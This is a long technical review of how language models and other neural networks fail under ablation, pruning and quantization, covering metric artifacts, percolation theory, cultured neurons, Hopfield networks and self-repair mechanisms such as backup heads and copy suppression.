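For a ten-token answer, the score is 60 percent when p is 0.95, 35 percent when p is 0.9, and 11 percent when p is 0.8. The expected number of wrong tokens, L(1 − p), rises linearly as p falls, from 0.5 to 1 to 2.

More than 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under just two measures. One required an exact match with the right answer, and the other gave credit on multiple-choice questions only when the right option had the highest probability. When Schaeffer and colleagues replaced the multiple-choice score for Google's LaMDA models with the Brier score, the squared error of the predicted probabilities, the sudden jumps disappeared.

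Exact matching tends to exaggerate early damage from ablation, because p^L falls fastest when p first drops below 1, while multiple-choice scoring tends to hide early damage. This may partly explain why pruned Llama-2-70B lost accuracy on GSM8K from the start but held its score on MMLU. It can't be the full explanation, because scores on HellaSwag, which is also multiple-choice, fell from the start.

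The measurements in *Understanding Performance Collapse in Layer-Pruned Large Language Models via Decision Representation Transitions* fit the table's pattern. As the researchers removed more layers from Llama3-8B and Qwen3-4B, the decision margin at the output never rose. It shrank until it crossed zero and then stayed negative. They interpret the crossing as a structural failure to reach a decision, but accuracy on multiple-choice questions would drop around that point even if nothing special happened in the network there. Deciding between these explanations would require the margin's slope near zero, because a margin that never rises could still fall abruptly.

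Accuracy can also hide how uncertain a model already is. In Huang's experiments, GPT-2 small got 99.5 percent of answers right on a word-copying task, although it typically gave the right word a probability of only about 44 percent. Ablating one of the five most important heads reduced that probability to about two thirds of its original value on average, which can happen without changing which word the model ranks first. On simple addition, the intact model scored zero, so ablation could still lower the probability of the right answer but not the accuracy.

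Two reasonable measures can disagree about the same output. After selective pruning of 30 percent of neurons, Siam and colleagues' larger mathematics model still solved 69 percent of problems, but 99.7 percent of its outputs ended in endless repetition, up from 46 percent when 25 percent of neurons were pruned. Most of these outputs contained a finished answer before the repetition began. The model had almost stopped being able to end its outputs, but its ability to solve problems had declined much less.

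### Drops that survive a change of method

Some sudden changes remain under smoother measures. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation on models saved at different stages of training. On two sets of exam questions, the probability of the right answer and the Brier score, like accuracy, began to improve only after the training loss had fallen below a certain point. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes experiments by Gu and colleagues on how models learn facts. They found sharp transitions, visible in the loss, as model size and the share of fact-rich training text increased.

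Those studies are about learning, but some sudden drops under ablation also appear on continuous measures. Qin and colleagues asked a 70-billion-parameter model for the capital of France and zeroed its three critical neurons one after another. The probability of "Paris" was 0.74 after the first removal, 0.46 after the second and 0.000005 after the third. Because probability is continuous, a pass mark cannot have created this drop. Rounding errors don't explain it either, because the collapses in three smaller models were almost identical at three levels of numerical precision.

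Liu and colleagues looked inside pruned image classifiers for signs that their accuracy cliffs were real. In VGG16, few activations in the layers they examined had changed sign after 94 percent of the weights were removed, but many had after 99.5 percent. This confirms severe internal damage after the cliff, but the two pruning levels are too far apart to show whether the damage arrived suddenly.

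In Pesce and colleagues' networks, accuracy and the variety of answers the network gave collapsed together. This is weaker evidence of a sudden change inside the network than agreement between independent measures would be, because both depend only on which answer the network ranks highest. The average uncertainty of each prediction was still changing after these two measures had reached their lowest values.

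The main ablation results differ in which of the three choices the researchers varied:

| Result | Order or selection | Replacement value | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four critical neurons in each of two Llama models (Qin and colleagues) | Every subset tested; collapse only without all four | Zero only | Perplexity only |
| Massive activations in Llama-2-7B (Sun and colleagues) | All removed together | Collapse with zero, none with the mean | Perplexity and accuracy agree |
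| Five mathematics heads in Llama-3.1-8B (*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*) | Far more damage than five random heads | Zero and mean nearly agree | Two mathematics tests agree |
| MLP neurons in Qwen2.5 models (Siam and colleagues) | Collapse by 10% in one order, none by 35% in another | Removal only | Accuracy and repetition worsen at different rates |
| Weights and channels in image classifiers (Liu and colleagues) | Cliffs under two schedules | Removal only | Accuracy |

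The mathematics heads come closest to passing all three checks, but that experiment removed five heads at once, so it showed a large drop but not whether the drop was sudden. Removing the four critical neurons does cause a sudden drop, which comes at the fourth removal whatever the order, but Qin and colleagues tested these combinations only by setting the neurons to zero.

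## Whether neural networks fail by losing connections

Percolation theory offers an explanation for sudden drops that persist when the ablation method changes. If we treat a neural network as a graph, with neurons as nodes and weights as links, ablation removes nodes, and the network might fail when no path connects its input to its output. For simple networks, we can calculate the point at which this connection is lost and compare it with the point at which trained networks fail.

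### When a layered network loses its last path

In Devlin and Sanders (2025), in *Dropout Neural Network Training Viewed from a Percolation Perspective*, the model network has L hidden layers of W neurons each, and every neuron links to every neuron in the next layer. Suppose an experimenter removes each hidden neuron independently with probability p. A layer loses all its neurons with probability p^W, so it keeps at least one with probability 1 − p^W. One survivor in each layer is enough for a path, because any two neurons in neighboring layers share a link. The layers are independent, so the chance that a path survives is

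(1 − p^W)^L.

If even one layer is empty, the output no longer depends on the input, and the network gives the same answer to everything. For ten layers of 100 neurons, the formula gives:

| Neurons removed at random | Average survivors per layer | Chance that a path survives |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | almost exactly 100% |
| 90% | 10 | 99.97% |
| 95% | 5 | 94% |
| 99% | 1 | 1% |

The drop comes when the average number of empty layers, L × p^W, reaches one. Solving for p gives L^(−1/W), or 97.7 percent for this network. At that point, a wide network has about ln L neurons left per layer. If the MLP layers of GPT-2 small were a plain stack of twelve layers with 3,072 neurons each and no residual stream, randomly removing about 99.9 percent of the neurons would disconnect it, leaving two or three per layer.

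Making a network deeper adds layers that could become empty, and making it wider protects each layer. Devlin and Sanders worked out how these effects balance as networks grow. If the width is c ln L for some constant c, the average number of empty layers is

L × p^(c ln L) = L^(1 + c ln p).

As L grows, this number goes to zero if p is below e^(−1/c) and to infinity if p is above it, so e^(−1/c) is a percolation threshold. Exactly at the threshold, a path survives with probability 1/e, or about 37 percent. Whatever fixed fraction of neurons the experimenter removes, a path almost always survives if width grows faster than the logarithm of depth, and almost never survives if it grows more slowly.

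This critical width is far smaller than the width of language models. When half the neurons are removed, it is the base-2 logarithm of the depth, or ten neurons per layer for a network of 1,024 layers. Language models have thousands of neurons per layer and usually fewer than 200 layers.

Disconnecting a network is even harder when links are removed instead of neurons. Two neighboring layers of 100 neurons share 10,000 links, and the critical width grows only with the square root of the logarithm of depth. The exact calculation is more difficult because the removed links that disconnect the network can be spread across several layers, but Devlin and Sanders prove upper and lower bounds. Their lower bound implies that at least one path through the ten-layer network is practically certain to survive when 95 percent of links are removed at random.

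They were mainly concerned with training with dropout. If dropout leaves no path through the network during a training step, the network learns nothing about the data from that step, so a very deep and narrow network might barely learn. They prove this for networks without biases and argue informally that it also holds for networks with biases. They warn that they have not shown that practical networks have the widths and depths at which this matters.

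### Networks that fail with their paths intact

Trained networks can fail long before they lose every path from input to output. In *Pruning-induced phases in fully-connected neural networks*, Pan, Aggarwal and Pixley (2026) trained networks with two to five hidden layers of 50 to 200 neurons to recognize handwritten digits. They zeroed random hidden neurons during testing, without retraining, and averaged the results over 20 training runs and 100 random removals per trained network.

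In networks trained with 10 percent dropout, accuracy fell from close to 100 percent at low removal rates to 10 percent, the level of guessing, at high ones. The transition came at about 60 percent of neurons removed. Even with only 50 neurons in each of five layers, the chance of having no path left at that point is about one in 25 billion, according to the formula. The threshold for losing all paths would be about 97 percent.

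The transition also moved when only the training changed. With 70 percent of neurons removed during testing, networks trained with less than about 25 percent dropout were past the transition, while those trained with 25 to 70 percent were not. Networks trained with more than 70 percent dropout had failed to learn. All these networks had the same wiring and lost the same share of neurons during testing, so the number of surviving paths cannot explain why only some worked.

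Pan and colleagues defined the transition by the effect of training data, not by connectivity. Networks trained on more images had a lower loss on new images below the transition and a higher loss above it. They removed neurons instead of links to avoid what they call the "trivial percolation limit", where the output becomes disconnected from the input. Removing neurons can also disconnect a network, but only at far higher removal rates than those at which their networks failed.

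A network can fail even when paths through it remain. Suppose a neuron adds up 100 inputs that each contribute about one point, 55 of them positive and 45 negative, for a total of 10. Random removal can make the total negative by taking out many more positive inputs than negative ones. If the surviving sum is roughly normally distributed, it has the wrong sign about 0.1 percent of the time after 10 percent of the inputs are removed, 16 percent after half are removed, and 31 percent after 80 percent are removed. In the ten-layer network above, at least one path is still almost certain to survive 80 percent removal. Training with dropout may help because it favors sums that are farther from zero.

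Physicists usually test for a phase transition by checking whether the change becomes sharper in larger systems. Pan and colleagues treated the number of training images as the system's size and varied it from 10,000 to 60,000. They prefer a description in which the transition narrows with a power of the logarithm of that number, as in some two-dimensional magnets. With their fitted exponent, it narrows by about 20 percent over this range. They also considered narrowing with a power of the number itself, which also gives about 20 percent at the smallest exponent they consider plausible. The data fit the logarithmic description better on average, but a sixfold range can hardly distinguish the two. Their three phases appear at every width and depth they tried, though the boundaries move.

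### Paths through a residual stream

Transformers are even harder to disconnect, because zeroing a block leaves the residual stream unchanged. If an experimenter zeroed every block, the model would be useless, but each token's embedding would still reach the end of the network.

Ablation can cut one kind of connection. Attention heads are the only route by which information from earlier tokens reaches the last one, so removing every head isolates the last token. In GPT-2 small, this requires removing all 144 heads, because one surviving head in any layer can, in principle, bring in information from earlier tokens. The chance that such a route survives is

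1 − p^144.

If the heads formed a plain stack of twelve layers with twelve heads each, the chance of keeping a path would be (1 − p^12)^12, where p is the chance that any given head is removed. With 90 percent of heads removed at random, the stack would keep a path about 2 percent of the time, because it needs at least one remaining head in every layer. In the real arrangement, the residual stream lets information skip any layer that has no heads left, so the network would lose its last route about once in four million tries.

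This calculation counts only possible routes. A surviving head may attend to the wrong tokens or copy the wrong information, so the model can fail at a task long before the last head is removed. The known collapses of language models also happen with the residual stream intact. Qin and colleagues' models collapsed after losing a handful of neurons out of millions or billions, far too few to disconnect a network that wide. *Understanding Performance Collapse in Layer-Pruned Large Language Models via Decision Representation Transitions* explains the collapse of layer-pruned models by their failure to settle on an answer rather than by lost paths. It tested only the removal of whole layers and leaves open whether thinning layers or storing weights less precisely disrupts decisions in the same way.

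### Phase transitions in language-model compression

Storing weights less precisely, called quantization, provides a useful comparison because it changes a network without deliberately removing links. Ma, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Model Hemorrhage and the Robustness Limits of Large Language Models*, compared quantization with two kinds of pruning. Structured pruning removes whole units, such as neurons, heads or layers, while unstructured pruning removes individual weights. A 2026 article by the same seven researchers, *Phase transitions in large language model compression*, describes sudden collapses as phase transitions. Gupta (2026), in *Capability-Guided Compression*, summarizes its thresholds, which differ somewhat from the earlier ones:

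| Method | Collapse or limit in the 2025 paper | Threshold in the 2026 article, according to Gupta |
|---|---|---|
| Structured pruning | about 50% removed | 30–45% removed |
| Unstructured pruning | stable below 60% removed | 55–65% removed |
| Quantization | 3 bits per weight | 3 bits per weight |
| Low-rank decomposition | – | 16–40% reduction |

A three-bit weight can take eight values, and a two-bit weight can take four. Rounding to so few values turns some small weights into zeros, but it should leave far more connections than a path requires. Low-rank decomposition replaces a large table of weights with the product of two thinner ones, and every input can still influence every output. If performance collapses under these methods too, a network can fail suddenly without losing its connections.

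Ma and colleagues report that accuracy under quantization declines linearly down to 3 bits and then collapses exponentially, but they also say that 2-bit quantization keeps more than 90 percent of the original performance. These findings are hard to reconcile unless they depend strongly on the model or the quantization method.

The pruning thresholds are far below the removal levels at which wide networks become disconnected. Their order does match percolation, which predicts that a network should tolerate losing a larger fraction of its weights than of its neurons. Removing half the neurons in two neighboring layers, for example, removes three quarters of the links between them. But almost any account of damage predicts the same order.

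### Pruning with retraining

The percolation account is more plausible for very sparse networks. The networks that Pesce and colleagues pruned in 5,000 steps, with retraining after each, collapsed when only about 1 percent of their links remained. In layers of 100 neurons, randomly keeping 1 percent of the links leaves each neuron with an average of one link to the next layer, the point at which a large network breaks up according to the general graph formula. In layers of 1,000 neurons, each would still have an average of ten, so whether the collapse fits the formula depends on the width of the layers.

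The experiments tested a fully connected network with four layers and an image network with five, each on handwritten digits and on handwritten Japanese characters. Before pruning, the fully connected network recognized 97 percent of the digits and 86 percent of the characters. On digits, it collapsed with less than 1 percent of its links left. On characters, it deteriorated earlier and more gradually before collapsing at about 1.2 percent. The image network showed the same difference between the two tasks. Wiring alone would not predict this difference, although pruning for different tasks can also leave different links.

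Pesce and colleagues describe the collapse with the formula used for continuous phase transitions:

A ∝ (p − p_c)^μ.

Here A is accuracy, p is now the share of links that remain, p_c is its critical value, and μ is the exponent that sets the shape of the decline. They fit a second exponent, θ, to the variety of answers the network gives. Random fluctuations prevented them from making a reliable estimate for the fully connected network on Japanese characters. They describe the exponents as qualitatively consistent and suggest that the networks belong to the same universality class, a group of systems whose transitions share the same exponents.

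The formula gives an accuracy of zero at p_c, but a network that guesses among ten classes still scores 10 percent. Researchers would have to measure accuracy from that level to use it as an order parameter. Even a perfect fit would not show that lost connections caused the decline, because accuracy measures performance rather than connectivity.

Because the uncertainty of the predictions kept changing, Pesce and colleagues infer that some pathways from input to output survived the collapse. Further training might therefore, in principle, restore the network.

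Their strongest evidence for the role of wiring comes from a different experiment, in which they repeatedly swapped the ends of pairs of links that had survived pruning. This changed which neurons were connected but kept the number of links each neuron had. They then trained the scrambled networks from starting weights taken from the original network. These networks learned, though less well than the original. Networks with the same number of links placed entirely at random could not be trained.

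The degrees therefore matter, perhaps because they help keep the network connected. Placing links at random can leave many neurons with no input or no output. The degrees may instead matter because they preserve information about the task. Digit images have blank margins, and a pruned network may keep many links from the central pixels and few from the margins. Scrambling would preserve that pattern, while random placement would waste links on blank pixels. Researchers could separate these explanations by comparing networks that have the same number of complete paths from input to output, but whose paths start at different pixels.

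The critical behavior is clear only with retraining, so a collapse in these experiments means that training no longer found a working network on the remaining links. Retraining makes the collapse a better test of the wiring but a worse guide to how the original network responds to damage. For most of the pruning, the surviving weights hardly changed over 100 steps. They changed substantially only near the collapse, and most of all in the final layer.

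### Living neurons

Percolation has much stronger support in networks of neurons grown in a dish. In *Percolation Approach to Study Connectivity in Living Neural Networks* (2010), Soriano, Breskin and colleagues measured the giant component directly in cultures of rat neurons. They gradually weakened the connections with a drug that blocks the receptors for excitatory signals. At each dose, they applied a rising voltage to the whole culture and recorded the fraction of neurons that fired.

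In an untreated culture, a few sensitive neurons fired first and set off all the others, so the response jumped almost at once from no neurons to all of them. At intermediate doses, some neurons had separated from the main group and fired at other voltages. The jump became smaller, and its size gave the share of neurons still in the giant component. At high doses there was no jump, and each neuron responded only to the voltage.

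Soriano and colleagues calculated the remaining connectivity from the drug's concentration:

c = 1 / (1 + concentration / 300 nM).

At a drug concentration of 300 nanomolar, half of the connectivity (c) remained. The giant component shrank continuously and disappeared at c = 0.36 in ordinary cultures. With inhibitory signals also blocked, it lasted until c = 0.24. Washing out the drug restored the original connectivity, so the neurons had not died.

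Their model assumes that one active input is enough to make a neuron fire, that the drug cuts connections instead of weakening them, and that the connections form no loops. Because none of these assumptions is realistic, they also simulated networks in which neurons needed five active inputs, connections weakened gradually, or both, and separately simulated networks with loops. The transition remained, and the simulations without loops all gave an exponent of about 0.66, in line with the measured values of 0.66 and 0.63.

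They infer from the exponent that most neurons have similar numbers of connections, because simulated networks with hubs gave exponents of 1 or more. But an exponent fitted over a wide range can differ from the one at the threshold. In an ordinary random graph, the exponent at the threshold is 1. The giant component holds 17.6 percent of the nodes when connectivity is 10 percent above the threshold and 79.7 percent when it is twice the threshold. A power law drawn through those two points has an exponent of 0.66. Fitted exponents are therefore weak evidence about wiring, including in pruned image networks, unless the measurements come very close to the threshold.

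The microscope also limited the experiment, because it could follow only about 600 of the 100,000 neurons in a culture (Eckmann, Feinerman and colleagues, 2010, *The Physics of Living Neural Networks*). This sample should represent the whole culture if neurons connect in much the same way everywhere, a reasonable assumption because cultured neurons wire themselves almost at random.

Eckmann and colleagues point out that cultured neurons have no assigned task and can make only a limited range of responses. Soriano and colleagues could therefore count a neuron as working if activity from the group reached it, without checking whether it passed on the right information. Percolation theory describes exactly this condition. But neurons in brains and trained networks have to do more than fire, and they are not wired at random. A digit classifier, for example, has to combine its inputs correctly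 as well as receive them.

### Attacks on hubs in memory networks

In Hopfield networks, damage to connections and damage to function can follow different rules. A Hopfield network is a simple model of memory that stores patterns of +1s and −1s, with one neuron for each entry. To recall a pattern, the network starts from a noisy version, and each neuron repeatedly takes the sign of the weighted sum of the other neurons' values. If recall succeeds, the network settles on the stored pattern.

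In *On the Importance of Hubs in Hopfield Complex Neuronal Networks under Attack*, Rodrigues, Barbosa and Costa built Hopfield networks with 800 neurons, some wired at random and some with hubs. They gave each network a stored pattern with 10 percent noise and measured the overlap between the recalled pattern and the original, which is 1 for perfect recall. Recall became worse as they stored more patterns, so they measured memory capacity as the number of patterns at which the overlap fell to 0.8.

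Removing the most connected neurons first reduced capacity more in networks with hubs than in random ones. Removing neurons at random affected both about equally. The Internet maps showed a similar difference between targeted attack and random failure. But hubs have more links, so removing them also removes more of the network's stored information.

Rodrigues and colleagues then removed up to 300 hubs, along with their links, from one network and an equal number of links at random from an identical one. The random removal reduced capacity more. If recall depended mainly on keeping the network connected, removing the hubs should have done more damage. They explain that losing a hub mostly damages the single entry of the pattern that the hub represents, while random link removal weakens the sums that determine all the entries.

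The scoring may have exaggerated this difference. In the implementation, a neuron whose inputs sum to zero keeps its previous value, so a removed hub keeps its value from the noisy input. If 10 percent noise means that one entry in ten has the wrong sign, a removed hub is still right 90 percent of the time. A network with no links would return the noisy input unchanged and have an overlap of 0.8, which is the threshold for successful recall. Scoring only the surviving neurons would show how much of the advantage comes from this rule.

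### Evidence that would establish a percolation transition

To show that a trained network fails by losing connections, researchers would need an order parameter that measures connectivity rather than performance. In a layered network, this could be the share of neurons that the input can still reach and that can still influence the output. If lost connections cause the failure, accuracy should collapse when this share does, and networks with plenty of such neurons left should keep working. The digit classifiers that failed at 60 percent removal do not fit this pattern.

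If neural networks fail by losing connections, the transition should also become sharper as the network grows. Pesce and colleagues describe no such test in their main text, and Pan and colleagues varied the amount of training data in their scaling analysis. Sharpening alone would not show that lost connections cause the failure, because Friedgut and Kalai's theorem implies the same for any large symmetric system, including one with no links. A sudden jump would not show it either, because ordinary percolation is continuous.

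The most demanding test is to predict the threshold from the wiring before removing any neurons. For five fully connected layers, the formula predicts that the last path will be lost when 96.8 percent of neurons have been removed if each layer has 50 neurons, and 99.2 percent if each has 200. Lost connectivity would be a good explanation for a network's collapse if the threshold rose this way as researchers widened the layers and stayed the same when they changed only the training.

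Gupta tried to predict which attention heads would fail earlier, using their activity rather than their wiring. The method scores each head by how many different features its activity contains and how evenly it uses them, on the theory that high-scoring heads have less redundancy and fail earlier. In GPT-2 Medium, the scores of the 384 heads had almost no correlation with the damage caused by zeroing each head (−0.066, not statistically significant). Protecting high-scoring heads during pruning gave a perplexity of 27.87, practically the same as the 27.86 from protecting low-scoring ones, while treating all heads equally gave 27.57. Gupta attributes the failure to the small model, the limited training of the tool that identified the features, and the use of perplexity instead of a reasoning test.

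Thresholds are also hard to predict from wiring in trained networks, because almost every neuron links to every neuron in the next layer but many of the weights are close to zero. Researchers might reasonably count only the strong links, but the predicted threshold then depends on the cutoff they choose. If the cutoff leaves each neuron with an average of 2.5 links in a random graph, the predicted threshold is 60 percent, which is where Pan and colleagues' classifiers failed. A different cutoff could match almost any other result, so researchers would have to choose the cutoff before seeing the ablation curve.

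## What the surviving components do after an ablation

The surviving parts of a transformer can change their behavior after an ablation, because removing an attention head changes the input to every later block. If some of those blocks make up for the lost head, performance can stay the same even though the head was useful. Researchers call this compensation self-repair. Percolation theory doesn't account for it, because the theory assumes that a surviving node works as before as long as it stays connected.

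Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure self-repair by comparing an attention head's direct effect with how much the correct token's logit changes when they ablate the head and let all later components react. The direct effect is the amount the head adds to that logit through the final sum, with every other component's output held fixed. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, later components have restored 0.3.

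### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, came across self-repair while tracing how GPT-2 small fills in "John" in the task about Mary and John. Three heads near the end of the network, called name movers, copy the name from the earlier token "John" to the output. Wang and colleagues ablated all three at once, replacing their outputs with averages from similar sentences with three unrelated names. The logit difference fell by only 5 percent. Other heads had begun to copy the name, and the researchers called the eight most influential of them backup name movers.

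Some of these eight backup heads were already active in the intact model. Four behaved much like name movers, two copied both names equally, and two favored the wrong name. Rushing and Nanda later found backup heads copying names in ordinary text too. A head can therefore act as a backup on one kind of sentence and contribute routinely on another.

Wang and colleagues guessed that dropout caused self-repair, because removing random neurons during training encourages a network to learn substitutes. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, so self-repair does not require dropout.

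### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues studied a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave it 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport a named athlete plays, and ablated whole attention blocks one at a time by replacing their outputs with outputs from other prompts. When they ablated a block with a large direct effect, a later attention block often increased its own contribution. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when it lost one.

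Late MLP blocks instead responded by lowering the score of the most likely token less than they had in the intact model. When the ablated block was in the middle of the network, where self-repair was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70 percent of the lost score.

McGrath and colleagues found that the surviving components' response increased roughly linearly with the damage across prompts. At layer 23 of 32, a straight line accounted for 92 percent of the variation. The slope stayed below one from layer 14 on, so the repair was incomplete on average.

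### Self-repair on ordinary text

Both studies used narrow sets of prompts, whereas Rushing and Nanda ablated individual heads in several model families on general training text. For each head, they looked at the 2 percent of tokens where its direct effect was largest. Self-repair was common among heads in the later layers, but it was partial and uneven. For a single head, it ranged from almost none of the head's contribution on some tokens to more than all of it on others, where the model predicted better without the head.

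Some of this repair involves no other component at all. Before computing the final scores, a transformer divides the residual stream by a measure of its overall size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division leaves every remaining contribution slightly larger. If S is the size before the ablation and S′ the size after it,

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect.

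Suppose the right token has a logit of 15, the ablated head contributed 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term adds 0.30 and the second subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that, in many layers, this rescaling offsets about 30 percent of a head's direct effect on average.

This part of self-repair depends on the replacement value. For one head in the small model Pythia-160M, S/S′ was above 1 on every token examined under zero ablation, but on 91 percent of them under resample ablation. Zeroing a different head in the same model sometimes raised the right token's score, even though that head had been supporting the token. Rescaling can therefore explain part of a flat stretch in a zero-ablation curve. Researchers can check for this by keeping S at its original value.

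Much of the remaining repair came from a few neurons in the last MLP block. These neurons lowered the correct token's score before the ablation and lowered it less afterward. The neurons involved varied between texts, and for one head that Rushing and Nanda examined closely, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors to the repair on more than 16 percent of the tokens. They concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation.

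### Copy suppression

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains one such response in detail. An attention head in the second-to-last layer of GPT-2 small lowers the score of any token that earlier layers predict if it has already appeared in the text. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again. The head attends to the earlier "love" and lowers the score for repeating it, which makes "war" more likely. This behavior accounts for about 77 percent of the head's effect on ordinary text.

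In the name task, the name movers predict the right answer, "John", but the head suppresses that prediction because "John" has already appeared. Ablating the name movers leaves the head with less to suppress. McDougall and colleagues calculated that this head and a similar one accounted for 39 percent of the self-repair that followed. Backup heads accounted for much of the rest by drawing more on "John" once the name movers had stopped copying it.

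Only the backup heads are redundant in the sense that they can do the name movers' job. A suppressor can soften the loss of the name movers' signal, but it can't supply the name. Suppose a suppressor always cancels a quarter of that signal. If the signal is 4, the suppressor subtracts 1 and the output receives 3. If an experimenter halves the signal, the output receives 1.5, and if the experimenter removes it, the output receives nothing. The suppressor has reduced the loss from 2 to 1.5 in the first case and from 4 to 3 in the second.

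### Accounting for the repair

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured the two kinds of response separately. They also used the name task. They ablated the heads that retrieve the right name, called retrieval heads, and broke down the resulting fall in the logit difference:

H = D − R − B − N

- D, the deficit, is the direct contribution of the ablated heads, which is now missing.
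- R, the release, is the amount by which the copy-suppression heads subtract less than before.
- B, the backup response, is the net change in the direct contributions of all other heads and MLP blocks, including the surviving retrieval heads.
- N is the effect of the final rescaling.
- H, the harm, is the fall in the logit difference that remains.

The equation is true by definition, apart from small numerical errors. R, B and N are positive when they offset the damage and negative when they add to it, and they sum to the total repair.

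In GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, Gupta and colleagues zeroed the ten retrieval heads with the largest direct contributions. The rest of the network restored 0.97 logits. The backup response supplied 0.51 of this and release 0.32, which leaves about 0.14 for the rescaling.

The suppressors subtracted 0.41 logits in the intact model, about 9 percent of its logit difference, so they could release at most that much without starting to favor the right name. With ten heads ablated, they had released more than three quarters of that amount. The backup response had more room to grow, and with twenty or more heads ablated it was at least twice as large as the release.

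At the largest ablations, the average logit difference was still positive, but it would have been negative if the surviving components had not changed. On this task, self-repair therefore lets the model keep preferring the right name under larger ablations than it otherwise would. How much of the self-repair comes from substitutes is less certain, because B is a net figure that rises both when one component supports the right name more and when another opposes it less.

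The same thing happened when the heads were damaged but still active. Gupta and colleagues stored each weight of ten retrieval heads in Pythia-410M in four bits, using deliberately poor settings. The heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the logit difference fell by only 0.54.

### Less repair in larger models

The Pythia models differ in size but were trained on the same data in the same order, which makes them useful for studying the effect of size. Ablating the same number of heads does different amounts of damage in each model, so Gupta and colleagues compared the models at an equal deficit of 0.5 logits. In the 410-million-parameter model, the surviving components made up about 0.55 logits, which left the logit difference slightly higher than before the ablation. In the 12-billion-parameter model, about 0.38 of the 0.5 logits remained unrepaired.

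The smaller model had much more suppression to release. When it was intact, its suppressors subtracted about 1.1 logits, a quarter of its logit difference, compared with 0.2 logits, or 5 percent, in the largest model. Gupta and colleagues suggest that small models favor the right name too strongly in the middle layers and correct this later, while larger models need less correction.

They then chose stronger ablations and tested them on 2,000 new prompts. The last column of the table shows the harm when they held the suppressors and the main backup heads at their original outputs, which prevented both from responding:

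| Parameters | Deficit (D) | Release (R) | Backup (B) | Rescaling (N) | Harm (H) | Harm with responses blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.12 | −0.07 | 0.73 |
| 1 billion | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.02 | 0.05 | −0.23 | 0.82 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.03 | −0.03 | 0.46 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.48 | 1.77 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
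| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.58 | 1.02 |

The three smaller models repaired all the damage, while 54 to 68 percent of it remained in the three larger ones. Repair appears to drop abruptly between 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters rather than decline steadily with size. Suppression cannot fully explain this, because the models with 1 and 1.4 billion parameters repaired the damage with almost no release.

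Blocking the responses increased the harm in every model, which is stronger evidence of repair than a change in direct contributions alone. In the three largest models, the harm exceeded the deficit, so their backup heads still help preserve the answer even though their net contribution looks small. The main response was spread over 34 heads in the 12-billion-parameter model but came from a single head in the 1-billion-parameter model. Gupta and colleagues suggest that opposing changes among many heads may partly cancel out, but they have not tested this.

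The results give reason to doubt that self-repair explains most long plateaus. Gromov and colleagues found that larger models generally tolerated the removal of more layers, but self-repair on the name task was weaker in larger models. If self-repair is also weaker in larger models on other tasks, their extra tolerance must come from something else.

The other reason is that large ablations can remove the components that would have done the repair. Gupta and colleagues also zeroed a random half of the heads in each model, sparing only the suppressors, and the average repair was close to zero. When they picked sets that overlapped heavily with the top ten retrieval heads, repair was positive but smaller in larger models. Self-repair therefore better explains a plateau over the first few targeted removals than one that lasts until half the network is gone.

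These comparisons cover one task, which uses sentences built from templates. The trend also appeared in OPT, a different model family. When Gupta and colleagues stored the retrieval heads' weights at four bits, the share of the deficit that remained as harm rose from 41 percent in the smallest OPT model to 98 percent in the largest one tested.

### Counterweights

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) propose that self-repair comes from later components that already oppose the signal in the intact model, with a fixed strength. On their account, when an ablation weakens the signal, the opposition weakens in proportion. A researcher who sees only the before and after may conclude that an inactive backup switched on.

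A complete ablation cannot distinguish between these accounts because it shows how the surviving components respond at only one signal strength. If the signal is weakened in steps, the response of an emergency reserve should stay flat until the signal falls below some level and then rise, while the response of a counterweight should change linearly from the start.

Ahmad and colleagues tested how four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judged whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed in one detail. In each model, one or two neurons, which the researchers call the core, accounted for more than half of the total effect on the verdict.

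### The dose axis

Let a be a core neuron's activation on one statement and a′ its activation on the partner. Their midpoint is m = (a + a′)/2, and their difference is Δ = a′ − a. If an experimenter sets the activation to v, the dose is

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ.

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged. A dose of 0 sets it to the midpoint, where it no longer distinguishes true from false, and a dose of −1 gives it the value for the opposite statement.

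Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner, so that m = 3 and Δ = −4. Setting the activation to 3 removes the signal and gives a dose of 0. Zero ablation gives a dose of −1.5, which pushes the neuron past its value for the false statement. If the two activations are 3.2 and 2.8, zero ablation gives a dose of −15. The same ablation can therefore be mild for one pair of statements and extreme for another.

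The dose from mean ablation is better centered but also varies. In Ahmad and colleagues' data, it averaged close to 0 but reached a magnitude of 5.1 for some pairs. They argue that part of what earlier studies recorded as noise in self-repair is this uncontrolled variation in dose.

### A nearly linear response

At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much each later unit contributed to the correct verdict. They replaced the unit's activation with the one it had on the partner statement and recorded how far the margin for the correct verdict fell. For unit r, they describe the contribution as

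E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ.

Here own_r is the unit's contribution when the core carries no information about truth, and γ_r is how strongly that contribution depends on the core's signal. The paper calls a unit a counterweight if γ_r is negative, meaning it contributes more as the signal weakens, and a relay if γ_r is positive, meaning it passes the signal on.

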